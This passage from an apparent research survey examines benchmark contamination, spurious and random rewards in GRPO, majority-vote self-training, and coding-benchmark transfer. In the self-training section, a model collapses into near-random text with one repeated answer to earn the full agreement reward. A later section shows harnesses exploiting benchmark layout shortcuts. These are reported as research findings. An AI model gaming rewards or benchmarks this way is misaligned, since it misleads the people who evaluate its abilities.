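The KL term penalizes every detail of the input that the summary retains, since it is zero only when $z$ is pure noise. The last term rewards the summary for helping to predict the answer. Together they should discourage the model from storing details that only identify a familiar example. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their strengths.

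The table shows the results for DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the Verilog problems written by people.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Problems where all ten attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.62% | 44.23% | 24.36% |
| Ordinary SFT | 42.63% | 57.77% | 27.56% |
| SFT with the bottleneck | 51.99% | 55.77% | 48.07% |

Like PAFT's token weights, the bottleneck mainly made the model more consistent, and pass@10 was slightly lower than after ordinary SFT. The gain was smaller in Python, where pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 51.28% to 54.57% for a related DeepSeek model and from 56.70% to 61.60% for Llama-3-8B.

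Wang and colleagues did not test program repair, so it is unknown whether a bottleneck would make a model like VulMaster less dependent on variable names. A bottleneck also would not correct a test set that shares programs with the training data. Researchers have to check for this overlap, which they can do only if they know what the model trained on. *VulKey* (2026), a vulnerability repair system, uses StarCoder, an open model with a searchable training set. A search of that set found 13 of the 435 test programs, and VulKey had repaired only two of them, so memorised code can have added very little to its score.

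## Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Memorised test problems may also explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points.

### Five rewards for the same model

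Shao and colleagues used GRPO, as Ke and colleagues did for program repair, and changed only the rule for assigning rewards. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Solutions that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 |
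| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that match this most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each solution with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward still carries some information, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right one and a solution must reach a readable final answer to be rewarded. The random reward carries no information, yet it also worked at several other probabilities, even when only one solution in a thousand received a reward of 1.

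Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The wrong-answer, random and format rewards almost never improved the models outside the Qwen family, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with the correct-answer reward.

### A habit that happened to help

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before this training. In 65% of its solutions, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, because it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on these solutions and 28.0% on the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its solutions.

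Requiring the model to begin its solutions with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which already used code in 92.2% of its solutions but was more accurate without code. During training, that model improved mainly because it stopped using code.

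Greater use of code explains only part of the gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code for every problem and kept the 60.9% accuracy of its code solutions, it would have gained about 11.5 points, roughly half of what it gained from the random reward. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, the format reward no longer raised MATH-500 accuracy, but the wrong-answer reward raised it as much as before. They suggest that training also reduced unhelpful behaviors such as repetition.

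The starting score of 49.4% also makes the gains look larger than they are. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting one worked example in the prompt raised it from 51.0% to 75.4%. Since changing the prompt was enough to produce these gains, the model evidently had the necessary skill before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism more broadly by comparing the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with higher published scores for the same models.

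### How random rewards could favour likely answers

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because GRPO scores solutions relative to their group, so a random reward raises a solution's probability as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues found a possible exception in GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much the model can change while it makes several updates on the same batch of solutions.

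Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. Once $\rho$ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO ignores updates that would push it further out but still applies those that bring it back. With random rewards, the average update to the token is therefore proportional to

$$\begin{cases} +\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

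A token that started with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before this rule pushed it down, which is impossible, so the rule can only push it up. The rule pushes down a token that started at 0.02 as soon as it exceeds 0.024. Clipping should therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which in this case included Python. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Accuracy did not improve reliably without clipping, although some runs improved by chance.

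Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiments, because the ordinary part averages out over many random rewards, while a small push in a constant direction accumulates.

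In a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues still give clipping as their explanation. They now add that large gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability. The conference version recommends using such rewards as a control, much like the no-change baseline in program repair.

### Old and new benchmarks

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen's gains came mostly from benchmark problems it had seen during its general training. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. The table shows their results beside the gains Shao and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME is an annual American mathematics competition, and the version of LiveMathBench is from May 2025.

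| Benchmark | Questions completed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Questions completed, Llama3.1-8B | Qwen's gain from random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Between −0.4 and 4.5 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

The range for AIME 2025 excludes only the correct-answer reward, which did clearly better on that test. With 40% of the question missing, Qwen gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The gains are smaller where the signs of memorisation are weaker, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten points is about three problems.

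For a larger test on new material, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others of the same length. The answers were often long decimals that the model could almost never match exactly, so the correct-answer reward gave partial credit for getting close.

With this reward, the model improved steadily until its average score exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which gradually disappeared with ten steps. A reward that favoured worse answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

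These experiments show that random rewards do not improve Qwen's mathematics in general. They are weaker evidence that memorised answers caused the gains on MATH-500, because being new to the model is not the only way long sums differ from those problems. A habit that helps with worded problems may not help much with arithmetic.

Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, which memorised answers alone cannot explain. However, it stopped using code when they reworded the questions. The two explanations may overlap. Wu and colleagues saw Python code in some of Qwen's solutions to incomplete questions, so the model may have learned both the problems and the habit of writing code from the same worked solutions, and clipping could strengthen either.

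Later work weakens the case for any single cause. Chen and colleagues used random rewards, without clipping, to train a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, so memorised test problems do not guarantee an improvement. Memorisation could still have contributed to the Llama result, because they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the model's base version and the stronger model it learned from.

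Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most of a model's solutions are already correct. Their analysis can explain why training is steadier for such models, but not why accuracy rises, since a random reward gives correct solutions no advantage on average.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains from uninformative rewards in an ordinary Llama model, but only on two kinds of task, which it calls Operation and Counterfactual. Llama almost never used code on these tasks before or after training, so a switch to Python cannot explain the gains.

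### Corrupting some of the answers

Real training data usually contain some wrong answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems.

Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answers corrupted as they did with clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the answers were corrupted. Once half of the answers were wrong, Llama models got worse in those subjects and Qwen models got worse on graph problems.

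Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for the tolerance. Each GRPO update combines many problems, and errors that point in different directions cancel out. If each reward has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, the average update is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G$$

where $G$ is the update from correct rewards. At 30%, the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size. At 50%, the reward is completely random and nothing remains of $G$. Flips that follow a common rule do not cancel. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, they destroyed the update's direction with the same share of errors.

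Cancellation does not explain why Llama did worse than Qwen. Rahman and colleagues found a clue in the training reward, which measures agreement with the training answers even when they are wrong. For Llama in mathematics, this reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, so the model was apparently learning whatever answers it was given. The low training loss of the vulnerability repair models was similarly a poor indicator of how they would perform on new programs.

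Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers. The table shows when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum, and how much each model had gained by then.

| Model | Training steps | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on hard science questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
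| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama quickly reached a high reward on the eight problems but improved least on both benchmarks. Its solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the small gains. But the reasoning in Llama's correct solutions supported the final answer much less often than in Qwen's, as judged by another language model. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen, because the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen models could also gain by learning the answer format.

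A second experiment avoids this problem by varying the preparation of a single Llama model. Rahman and colleagues trained some copies on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned all the copies on the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or final solutions only, and then ran reinforcement learning with 70% of the answers corrupted. The copy trained on both the mathematical text and full reasoning improved most. The copy trained on full reasoning without the mathematical text made no meaningful gain, and the copy trained on the mathematical text and final solutions improved only modestly.

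### Rewarding agreement

Shao and colleagues' majority-vote reward used fixed labels from the original model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) instead updated the labels as the model changed. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to a problem, and those with the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions give the wrong answer 12, ten give the correct answer 15, and the rest give various other answers. The reward favours 12 and penalises 15. If all 32 solutions eventually give 12, they all earn the maximum reward, and comparing them provides no signal to change. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result: training on one problem drives the model towards its most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

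The method can still improve accuracy because other problems in the batch also affect the update. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems on which a Qwen model's majority answer was wrong. The update from the whole batch, including the wrong labels, made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

Shafayat and colleagues tested their model on three competition benchmarks it had not trained on. Self-training roughly doubled the model's peak average accuracy. With two of the three training sets, self-training essentially matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

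The training reward jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the full reward for agreement on any problem, including new ones, without the model having to solve anything. Unlike scattered wrong labels, this error does not cancel within a batch, because all the problems share it.

The collapse may not affect every skill. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after a majority-vote collapse in mathematics and found similar scores on two coding benchmarks and MMLU-Pro. The paper suggests that the models mainly learned to give a consistent wrong final answer, while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, saw nearly random text, so the damage may depend on the model or on how long training lasts.

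Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. They held back 1% of the DAPO problems with correct answers, which was enough to identify a good time to stop training. Using fixed labels from the original model, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems had the same effect, and these problems could be chosen without correct answers by measuring how often the model's answers to the same problem matched.

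These remedies were tested on a model that was already good at mathematics. When Rahman and colleagues tried majority voting more widely, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model achieved lasting gains. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

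## Training for one coding benchmark and testing on others

Developers often tune a coding model for SWE-bench and then present the higher score as a general improvement in coding. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such gains carry over to other tasks.

The researchers made transfer as easy as they reasonably could. Django, a Python framework for building websites, supplies 46% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version of the benchmark. They therefore built three new tasks from Django's own code. In method generation, the model gets a description of a missing method (a function that belongs to a class) and writes it. In method completion, it gets the first half of a method and writes the rest. In program repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the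 error output from Django's tests, and has to find and rewrite that method. All three tasks use the same 359 methods. The model has one attempt at each, without an agent's tools, and its code has to pass the relevant Django tests. As a more distant comparison, the researchers added 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

### Seven models tuned for SWE-bench

The first experiment used seven public models whose developers had trained them on records of agents resolving software issues. The table shows how each model's scores differ, in percentage points, from those of the model it started from. The first four started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the next two from the 7B version, and DeepSWE-Preview from Qwen3-32B.

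| Model | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
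| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell. Six of the ten gains were in method generation. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, which is surprising because resolving an issue usually means fixing a bug. Many of the changes are small, though. On the Django tasks, a change of 2.5 points amounts to nine methods, which could easily be chance.

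SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B account for most of the losses, including about 87% of the net loss on the Django tasks. Both sometimes did not follow the format instructions, and an answer in the wrong format could not pass the tests. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for instance, often wrapped its code in stray tags. Among the other five models, 11 scores fell and nine rose, and the average change on the Django tasks was −1.6 points. These five models gained 17 to 33 points on SWE-bench, with almost no benefit and little harm on the other benchmarks.

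Shibaev and colleagues also looked at every Django problem that a starting model had solved and its tuned version had not. They attribute 47.2% of these cases to format or parsing errors and the remaining 52.8% to real coding mistakes. The division is rough, because the second group includes syntax errors, which an answer in the wrong format can also cause.

A further test put some of the models back into an agent environment, where they had ten steps to explore the files and write the missing method.

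| Model | Generation, plain prompt | Generation, agent with ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Inside the environment, both tuned models did far better than the models they started from. Much of what they learned was apparently how to work as an agent, which a plain prompt doesn't require. The ten-step limit also held them back, since SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5% with 75 steps. The researchers did not test the untuned models with 75 steps, so some of the gap may exist only because those models work slowly.

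### Training on one Django task at a time

In the second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models on one Django task at a time, using 3,180 other methods. They kept related classes on the same side of the train-test split so that neither model would train on a close relative of a test method.

| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
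|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | **+7.0** | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | **+5.3** | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | **+13.1** | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

All six scores on the trained task (in bold) rose. Of the other 18, five rose and 13 fell. These models were trained on the same codebase the tests came from, so unfamiliar code cannot explain the lack of transfer between the Django tasks.

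The largest losses came from training on completion, where the right answer is only the second half of a method. The researchers attribute the 7B model's low scores to overfitting to that format. Its LiveCodeBench score fell by only 0.3 points, so the model could still write programs, which supports their explanation.

Training on repair improved generation in both models, but training on generation made both worse at repair. One possible reason is that repairing a method requires finding the bug and then writing a complete method, while training on generation gives no practice at finding bugs.

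Some training does transfer, at least to similar benchmarks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks built by experts, and pass@1 rose on all six outside benchmarks. The score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The model also improved in two agent environments not used in training, so it had learned more than the conventions of one environment. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) trained agents mainly on Python and found large gains on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. It attributes these gains to a first training stage on 300,000 records of agents working without running any code. A model that skipped this stage resolved only 30.8% of the multilingual problems.

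These results are compatible with the Django experiments because the test conditions differed. Models still worked as agents on the outside benchmarks, but had to do the Django tasks without their tools. The reinforcement learning study also used a different kind of training data.

### Training on half a benchmark

A gain can also fail to extend to all tasks of the same type. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training data that contain reworded benchmark problems. They call such an item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, and training on these items soft contamination.

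Exact duplicates, like those in the vulnerability datasets, are fairly easy to find by comparing text, but semantic duplicates are harder to find this way. The developers of the model Olmo 3 publish all of its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of it and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and fewer than 1% of those for MBPP.

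Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks randomly into two halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of the "seen" half, then tested it on the original problems from both halves. A model that merely recognises problems should improve only on the seen half. If it also improves on the unseen half, it has learned something more general, but what it learned may still apply only to that benchmark. They therefore paired each benchmark with a related one as a control. They call it shallow generalisation when the model improves on the unseen half but not on the control.

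MuSR contains questions about stories such as murder mysteries, and its control, TrueDetective, contains detective puzzles. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and its control, ARC-Challenge, contains school science questions. The control for MBPP is HumanEval.

| Benchmark and training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
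| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28.3% → 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 28–39% | 28–37% | 50.1% → 49–51% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

(The ranges cover several ways of rewriting the problems.)

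MuSR best fits the description of shallow generalisation, since both halves gained about 20 points and the control stayed flat. But Olmo 3 was close to random guessing on TrueDetective, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The ZebraLogic results are also difficult to interpret, because about half of the test set was in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

MBPP, the only programming benchmark of the three, is the exception. Training on semantic duplicates of its problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. Training on exact copies helped mainly on the seen half, which suggests that the model memorised those answers. Rewriting the problems may have made memorising harder and so pushed the model to learn something more useful, much as varied prompts did for Lin and colleagues.

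It is also unclear whether the gains on the unseen half depend on duplication. For a problem in that half, a duplicate of another MuSR problem is just more practice on the same kind of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were numerically most similar to MuSR problems. This barely changed the score, but none of those texts was a MuSR-like problem. Training on newly written puzzles that duplicate nothing in the benchmark would be a better comparison. The worked solutions also came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have learned a good method for this type of puzzle from them.

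In a second experiment with a more realistic amount of contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each seen MuSR problem. After ten passes, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

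### A lower loss and fewer repairs

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one repair benchmark while lowering it on another. Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, fine-tuned several small code models on about 129,000 Java fixes from GitHub. They counted a bug as repaired if any of ten patches passed the tests. The table shows results for DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, one of the strongest models in the study, with loss and exact match measured on held-out GitHub fixes.

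| Training | Loss | Exact match | HumanEval-Java (163 bugs) | Defects4J (219 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0% | 94 | 72 |
| All weights, one pass | 0.44 | 15% | 54 | 84 |
| All weights, three passes | 0.56 | 26% | 64 | 80 |
| LoRA, one pass | 0.43 | 9% | 106 | 100 |

After one pass over the training data, the two kinds of fine-tuning had nearly the same loss, and full fine-tuning had the higher exact-match score. But the LoRA model repaired almost twice as many HumanEval-Java bugs. A developer who looked only at held-out GitHub fixes would probably have chosen the fully fine-tuned model.

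Full fine-tuning cut DeepSeekCoder's repairs from 33 to 15 on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithms. StarCoder-3B's repairs fell from 32 to 11 on QuixBugs and from 94 to 37 on HumanEval-Java, but stayed at 63 on Defects4J. CodeT5-base, a weaker model, improved from 4 to 39 on HumanEval-Java and from 8 to 75 on Defects4J.

Macháček and colleagues blame overfitting and differences between the training data and the benchmarks. DeepSeekCoder had certainly overfitted by the third pass, when it matched 82% of the training fixes exactly. But the drop on HumanEval-Java came in the first pass, while the held-out loss was still falling, so a difference between the datasets explains the drop better. Defects4J and the training data both contain real bugs from open-source projects, whereas the other two benchmarks consist of small exercises.

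Silva, Fang and Monperrus (2023), in *RepairLLaMA*, saw a milder version of this split. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B with LoRA on Java fixes from GitHub, and in one variant the model had to write replacements for the buggy lines without seeing them. With fine-tuning, this variant's correct repairs rose from 83 to 102 of 488 bugs in Defects4J but fell from 103 to 99 of 162 in HumanEval-Java. They suspect that forgetting caused the drop.

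Four bugs are weak evidence that the training erased the model's knowledge of small exercises. The final RepairLLaMA model was trained on the same collection of fixes, but its input also included the buggy lines as a comment. It repaired 109 HumanEval-Java bugs, compared with 91 for the untrained model with the same input. If the training had erased that knowledge, this version should have done worse too.

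### Four explanations for poor transfer

A low score on a second benchmark fits at least four explanations, which call for different tests.

| Explanation | What happened in training | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model learned a pattern peculiar to the benchmark | The score falls when the pattern goes but the tasks stay the same |
| Forgetting | The model lost a skill it had before | It fails under every prompt and format, and needs substantial retraining |
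| Format mismatch | The model kept the skill but answers in the wrong form | The score recovers with another prompt or environment |
| Ordinary specialisation | The model learned a real skill that the second benchmark does not need | New tasks of the trained kind improve, and other scores stay flat |

Forgetting and format mismatch are easy to confuse. In 2026, researchers separated them with an experiment on general chat data. They had fine-tuned models on answers written by a different model, and some became much worse at mathematics, even though the training was not about mathematics. The researchers then trained on a mix of prompts, pairing one label with answers in the model's own style and another label with the other model's answers. Afterwards, accuracy in mathematics fell only when prompts carried the second label.

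The same weights produced both results, so the model still had the skill but had learned to answer in one context in a way that worked badly. A little extra training on the model's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the accuracy, again without mathematics problems. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, two Qwen models still showed the separation, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got worse under both labels.

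The experiment also suggests that "format" can include the style in which a model reasons. The models gave readable answers but seemed to reason poorly in a borrowed style. Some of the real coding mistakes that Shibaev and colleagues counted could have a similar cause, which a check for unreadable answers would not detect.

Format mismatch best explains the results for SWE-agent-LM-7B, which did four times as well at method generation once it was back in an agent environment. Most of the other SWE-bench models' scores elsewhere changed little, which fits ordinary specialisation. The case for forgetting is strongest for the models that Macháček and colleagues fully fine-tuned, because LoRA avoided the damage. Even there, StarCoder-3B recovered from 26 to 37 repairs on HumanEval-Java between the first and third passes through the same GitHub fixes, which would be odd if the first pass had erased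 the skill. A short round of training on the original model's own answers would be a quick way to test for forgetting, and could also show whether the model trained on planted bugs, whose LiveCodeBench score nearly halved, could still write programs.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a shortcut. SWE-bench and the Django tasks differ in their tools, inputs and outputs, so a drop in score from one to the other doesn't show which pattern a model relied on.

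### Keeping most of the weights unchanged

Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* that ordinary SFT on a large set of code edits made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse at both writing and editing code. To avoid damaging old skills, their alternative, SeleKT, limits how much of the model can change during training. They used it to produce a family of models called NextCoder.

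SeleKT trains all the weights with ordinary cross-entropy. After each pass through the data, it compares the current weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, keeps the 5% that have changed most, and resets the rest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{base}} + \gamma \odot (\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight in the top 5% and 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training then continues from the result, so the next pass can keep a different 5%. LoRA, by contrast, fixes in advance which parameters training can change.

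The first three benchmarks in the table test code editing. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to HumanEval and MBPP, measure how well a model writes code from a description.

| Training | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit | Aider | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 48.1% | 59.4% | 85.4% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 70.1% | 36.7% | 48.9% | 79.3% | 67.2% |
| LoRA | 70.7% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 70.9% |
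| SeleKT | 81.1% | 50.5% | 65.7% | 84.8% | 72.0% |

SeleKT improved all three editing scores and kept nearly all of the model's ability to write code. LoRA lowered every score, so developers cannot rely on it to protect a model as it protected DeepSeekCoder in the Java experiments.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried applying the reset only once, after the last pass of full fine-tuning. This version scored 84.2% on HumanEvalFix and 50.0% on CanItEdit, far above ordinary SFT. It also beat the original model by 10.4 and 1.9 points, respectively. Ordinary SFT had apparently taught the model something useful about editing, but many smaller weight changes cancelled the benefit. A shortcut in the training data would not explain why undoing those changes helped. On Aider, which involves editing files in conversation, the single reset reached only 53.2%, so repeating the resets mattered there.

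The larger models showed the same contrast on Aider Polyglot, a difficult benchmark that covers several programming languages. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 16.4% before training, 8.4% after SFT and 21.9% after SeleKT. But SeleKT changes neither the data nor the loss. If a shortcut depends on a small number of large weight changes, the reset will not remove it.

### Changing the benchmark but not the tasks

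Finding a shortcut requires a benchmark that changes one thing at a time. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's harness, the software around the model that controls its instructions, memory, searches and tools. Developers can let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness to raise a benchmark score. The model's weights stay fixed, which rules out forgetting.

Testing the new harness on held-out tasks does not solve the problem if all the tasks share the same layout. The OfficeQA benchmark, for example, asks questions about US Treasury documents. In 95.2% of cases, a statement of units (such as "in thousands of dollars") comes directly before a table. A harness that always looks for the units there will also do well on held-out questions, but may fail on documents with another layout.

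Their method, CHASE, uses two AI agents. The first edits the harness. The second searches for a change to the benchmark's presentation that removes as much of the improvement as possible while leaving every question and answer intact. If $G$ is a harness's gain over the initial version, the second agent tries to maximise

$$\Delta = G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{altered}}$$

Automatic checks reject alterations that affect the task itself. If an alteration passes these checks and reduces the gain on fresh tasks, CHASE saves it. Later versions of the harness must keep their gain under every saved alteration, within a small tolerance.

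The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks with shortcuts that the researchers planted and could therefore remove. HarnessEvolve, a rival method, checks its edits on held-out tasks.

| Harness | Original tasks | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

On the original tasks, HarnessEvolve improves on the initial harness by 11.7 points and CHASE by 5.3. Without the shortcuts, HarnessEvolve's gain shrinks to 3.0 points, while CHASE's grows to 23.1. The initial harness also lost most of its score, so the agent was already relying on the shortcuts before anyone optimised the harness.

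On 21 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, changing the format of the issues and the order of fields in the tools' output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8, while CHASE's gain fell from 11.4 to 10.5. This comparison favours CHASE, because its harness had to withstand the same change during development. The margin of error is also wide with only 21 tasks.

A second version of OfficeQA is a fairer test because it has different documents, which neither method used during optimisation. The initial harness answered 27.0% of the questions correctly, HarnessEvolve 24.1% and CHASE 30.4%. On the first version, HarnessEvolve scored slightly higher than CHASE. The second version had only 90 questions, so CHASE's lead over the initial harness could be due to chance, but its lead over HarnessEvolve was statistically significant.
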